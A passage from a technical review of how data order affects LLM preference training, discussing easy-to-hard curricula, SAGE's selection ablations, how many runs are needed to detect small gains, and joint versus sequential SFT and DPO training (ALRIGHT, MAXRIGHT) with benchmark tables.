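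Pairs with small quality gaps are also more likely to be mislabelled. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single rater mislabels 5% of pairs with a reward gap of 3 and 38% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. An easy-to-hard curriculum based on quality gaps therefore tends to put the mislabelled pairs last, where they do the most harm in the example above if the learning rate is constant. This might contribute to the drop that Gao and colleagues saw when training reached the difficult pairs, although they attribute it to the limits of the model.

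With a learning rate that decays over the whole run, the same easy-to-hard curriculum comes close to filtering out the difficult pairs, because they get the smallest steps. Under linear decay to zero, the second half of the data gets a quarter of the total step size. A gain over shuffled training could then come from the lower weight on difficult pairs rather than from the order, and a developer could get it by assigning those weights directly. A run that sorts the data but keeps the learning rate constant would separate the two explanations.

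*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes another way to use the difficult pairs. It measures difficulty from the ratings that come with the data, and trains on the difficult pairs with the SFT loss rather than discarding them. This makes sense for near ties between good responses, where the label hardly matters because either response is worth imitating. DPO would lower the probability of one of them for little reason. But when the rejected response in a difficult pair contains a subtle error, the SFT loss discards the comparison that made the pair informative.

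### SAGE as a curriculum

SAGE, which trains on the pairs with the highest scores under the current policy, also shifts towards harder pairs during training. Before training, Wu, Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how obvious the difference between the two solutions in each pair was and how good the rejected one was. They used these ratings to class 2,674 of the 4,134 pairs as easy, 1,046 as medium and 414 as hard. The training mix then changes linearly from 90% easy and 10% medium pairs to 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. Every 25 steps, SAGE scores a new pool of pairs with the current policy. It keeps all of them at first, but only the highest-scoring 40% by the end.

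Averaged over the run, SAGE's schedule gives 65% easy, 25% medium and 10% hard pairs, almost exactly the composition of the dataset, so the pools alone reorder the data without changing its overall mix. But selection is strictest at the end, when hard pairs are most common, so a hard pair is less likely to be kept than an easy one with the same rank in its pool. This makes the effects of SAGE's curriculum and its selection hard to separate.

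As a control, Wu, Cai and colleagues trained on a random subset of the same size, which lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 37.5% to 35.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 59.0% to 54.0% for the 7-billion one. SAGE's advantage therefore doesn't come from using less data. They also removed the parts of the method one at a time and reported the results on four benchmarks for the smallest model.

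| Removed from SAGE | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pools sorted by difficulty | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Selection by score | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

Removing selection lowered the four-benchmark average by 2.2 points, about three times the 0.8 points lost by removing the curriculum's pools. Across five seeds, SAGE's scores on these benchmarks had standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.1 points. If the benchmarks vary independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the four-benchmark average. In that case, chance could explain the 0.8-point loss but probably not the 2.2-point loss.

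No run trains on SAGE's selected pairs in a shuffled order, so the effect of order alone is still an open question. The random subset differs from SAGE's selection in both its pairs and their sequence. The five-seed study varied the shuffling and the sampling of pools, so its standard deviation is a fair guide to this kind of noise, but the study covers only the smallest model. The other three models have one run each. SAGE used noise-contrastive alignment, a loss that classifies each response separately, so its results might not carry over to DPO.

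SAGE's average over eight benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With that much variation, by Sweeney's formula, detecting a true gain of half a point from reordering would take 23 runs per order, while detecting a gain of two points would take two. Most papers on preference losses report fewer than 23 runs, so small benefits from a curriculum can easily appear by chance and are hard to confirm.

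SAGE provides evidence about orders that a developer fixes before training. When Wu, Cai and colleagues scored all pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250, the rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5. Gao and colleagues, however, found that the order in which models learn pairs is very stable. The two results are compatible because models can learn pairs in nearly the same order in every run even if the pairs most worth training on change as the model learns. A fixed order from easy to hard can still follow that change if it moves on to harder pairs at about the right speed.

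### Separate stages or joint training

The largest choice of order is usually between whole stages. Most developers finish SFT before they start preference training, and each stage then moves the model away from what the other one optimised. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that training on both objectives together is better. They measure success by a weighted sum of the two losses:

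$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Their main theorem states that there are datasets for which, for every λ between 0 and 1, DPO followed by SFT keeps this sum a constant distance above its lowest possible value, even after arbitrarily long training.

A policy with two possible responses shows how the order of the data can change the result. Suppose the preference data favour response A, while the SFT data contain only response B. If $m$ is the log-odds of A, the reference model is neutral and β = 1, the losses are $-\log\sigma(m)$ for DPO and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ for SFT. With equal weights of 1/2, the weighted sum is lowest at $m = 0$, where it is 0.69. If DPO comes first and raises $m$, a long SFT stage then lowers it again. At $m = -5$ the sum is 2.51, and more SFT increases it further.

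The two datasets in this example contradict each other directly. The theorem proves only that bad datasets exist, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular pair of datasets is affected. Fernando and colleagues also give a toy example in which some parameters are good for both losses, but the sequential method doesn't reach them because each stage optimizes only one loss.

The order in the theorem occurs when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model on new data. In the more common order, with SFT first, DPO uses a reference model to limit how far the policy moves. Fernando and colleagues argue that this can't prevent forgetting, because the preference data and the SFT data contain different prompts. The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the preference data, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other data. Small steps do help,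 though. SAGE's experiments used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the SFT stage and a tenth of that in the preference stage.

A simple way to train jointly is to compute both losses at every step and add them with weights, but on Pythia-1B this raised the running time by over 50%. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation. ALRIGHT picks one loss at random at each step, DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. Its average update equals that of the weighted sum, and they prove that the distance from the optimum shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further above its own minimum, after weighting. It needs estimates of both minima from separate training runs, and it saves time by comparing the losses only at intervals. When the interval was 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives, much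 as it does with separate stages.

ALRIGHT in effect shuffles the two datasets together. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF as the preference data and instructions answered by GPT-4 as the SFT data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's response better than the one in the HH-RLHF test set. The percentages in the headings are DPO's share of the training.

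| Method | MMLU, 25% | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 75% | Win rate, 25% | Win rate, 50% | Win rate, 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate stages | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

All three joint methods beat separate stages by 18 to 31 points on win rate, far more than shuffling noise is likely to explain. The MMLU results are much weaker. Fernando and colleagues say their methods consistently surpass the baselines on it, but ALRIGHT is slightly below separate stages at 50%, and MAXRIGHT is below them at 25%. Each entry is a single number without an error bar, and ALRIGHT's score moves by almost three points between neighbouring settings.

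The win rate for training in separate stages is also odd. It rises and then falls as DPO's share grows, but if forgetting were the whole explanation, more DPO should have helped throughout. Tuning the learning rate separately for each stage would show whether this sequential baseline was as strong as it could have been.

Whether forgetting SFT is a fault depends on what SFT was for. If it taught the model facts or a skill that the preference data don't cover, a rise in the SFT loss is a problem. But SFT also teaches the model to imitate mediocre responses. A developer who uses SFT only to give DPO a reasonable starting point wants the policy to unlearn some of that imitation, which the weighted sum penalizes. Separate stages also let a developer evaluate the SFT model before continuing.
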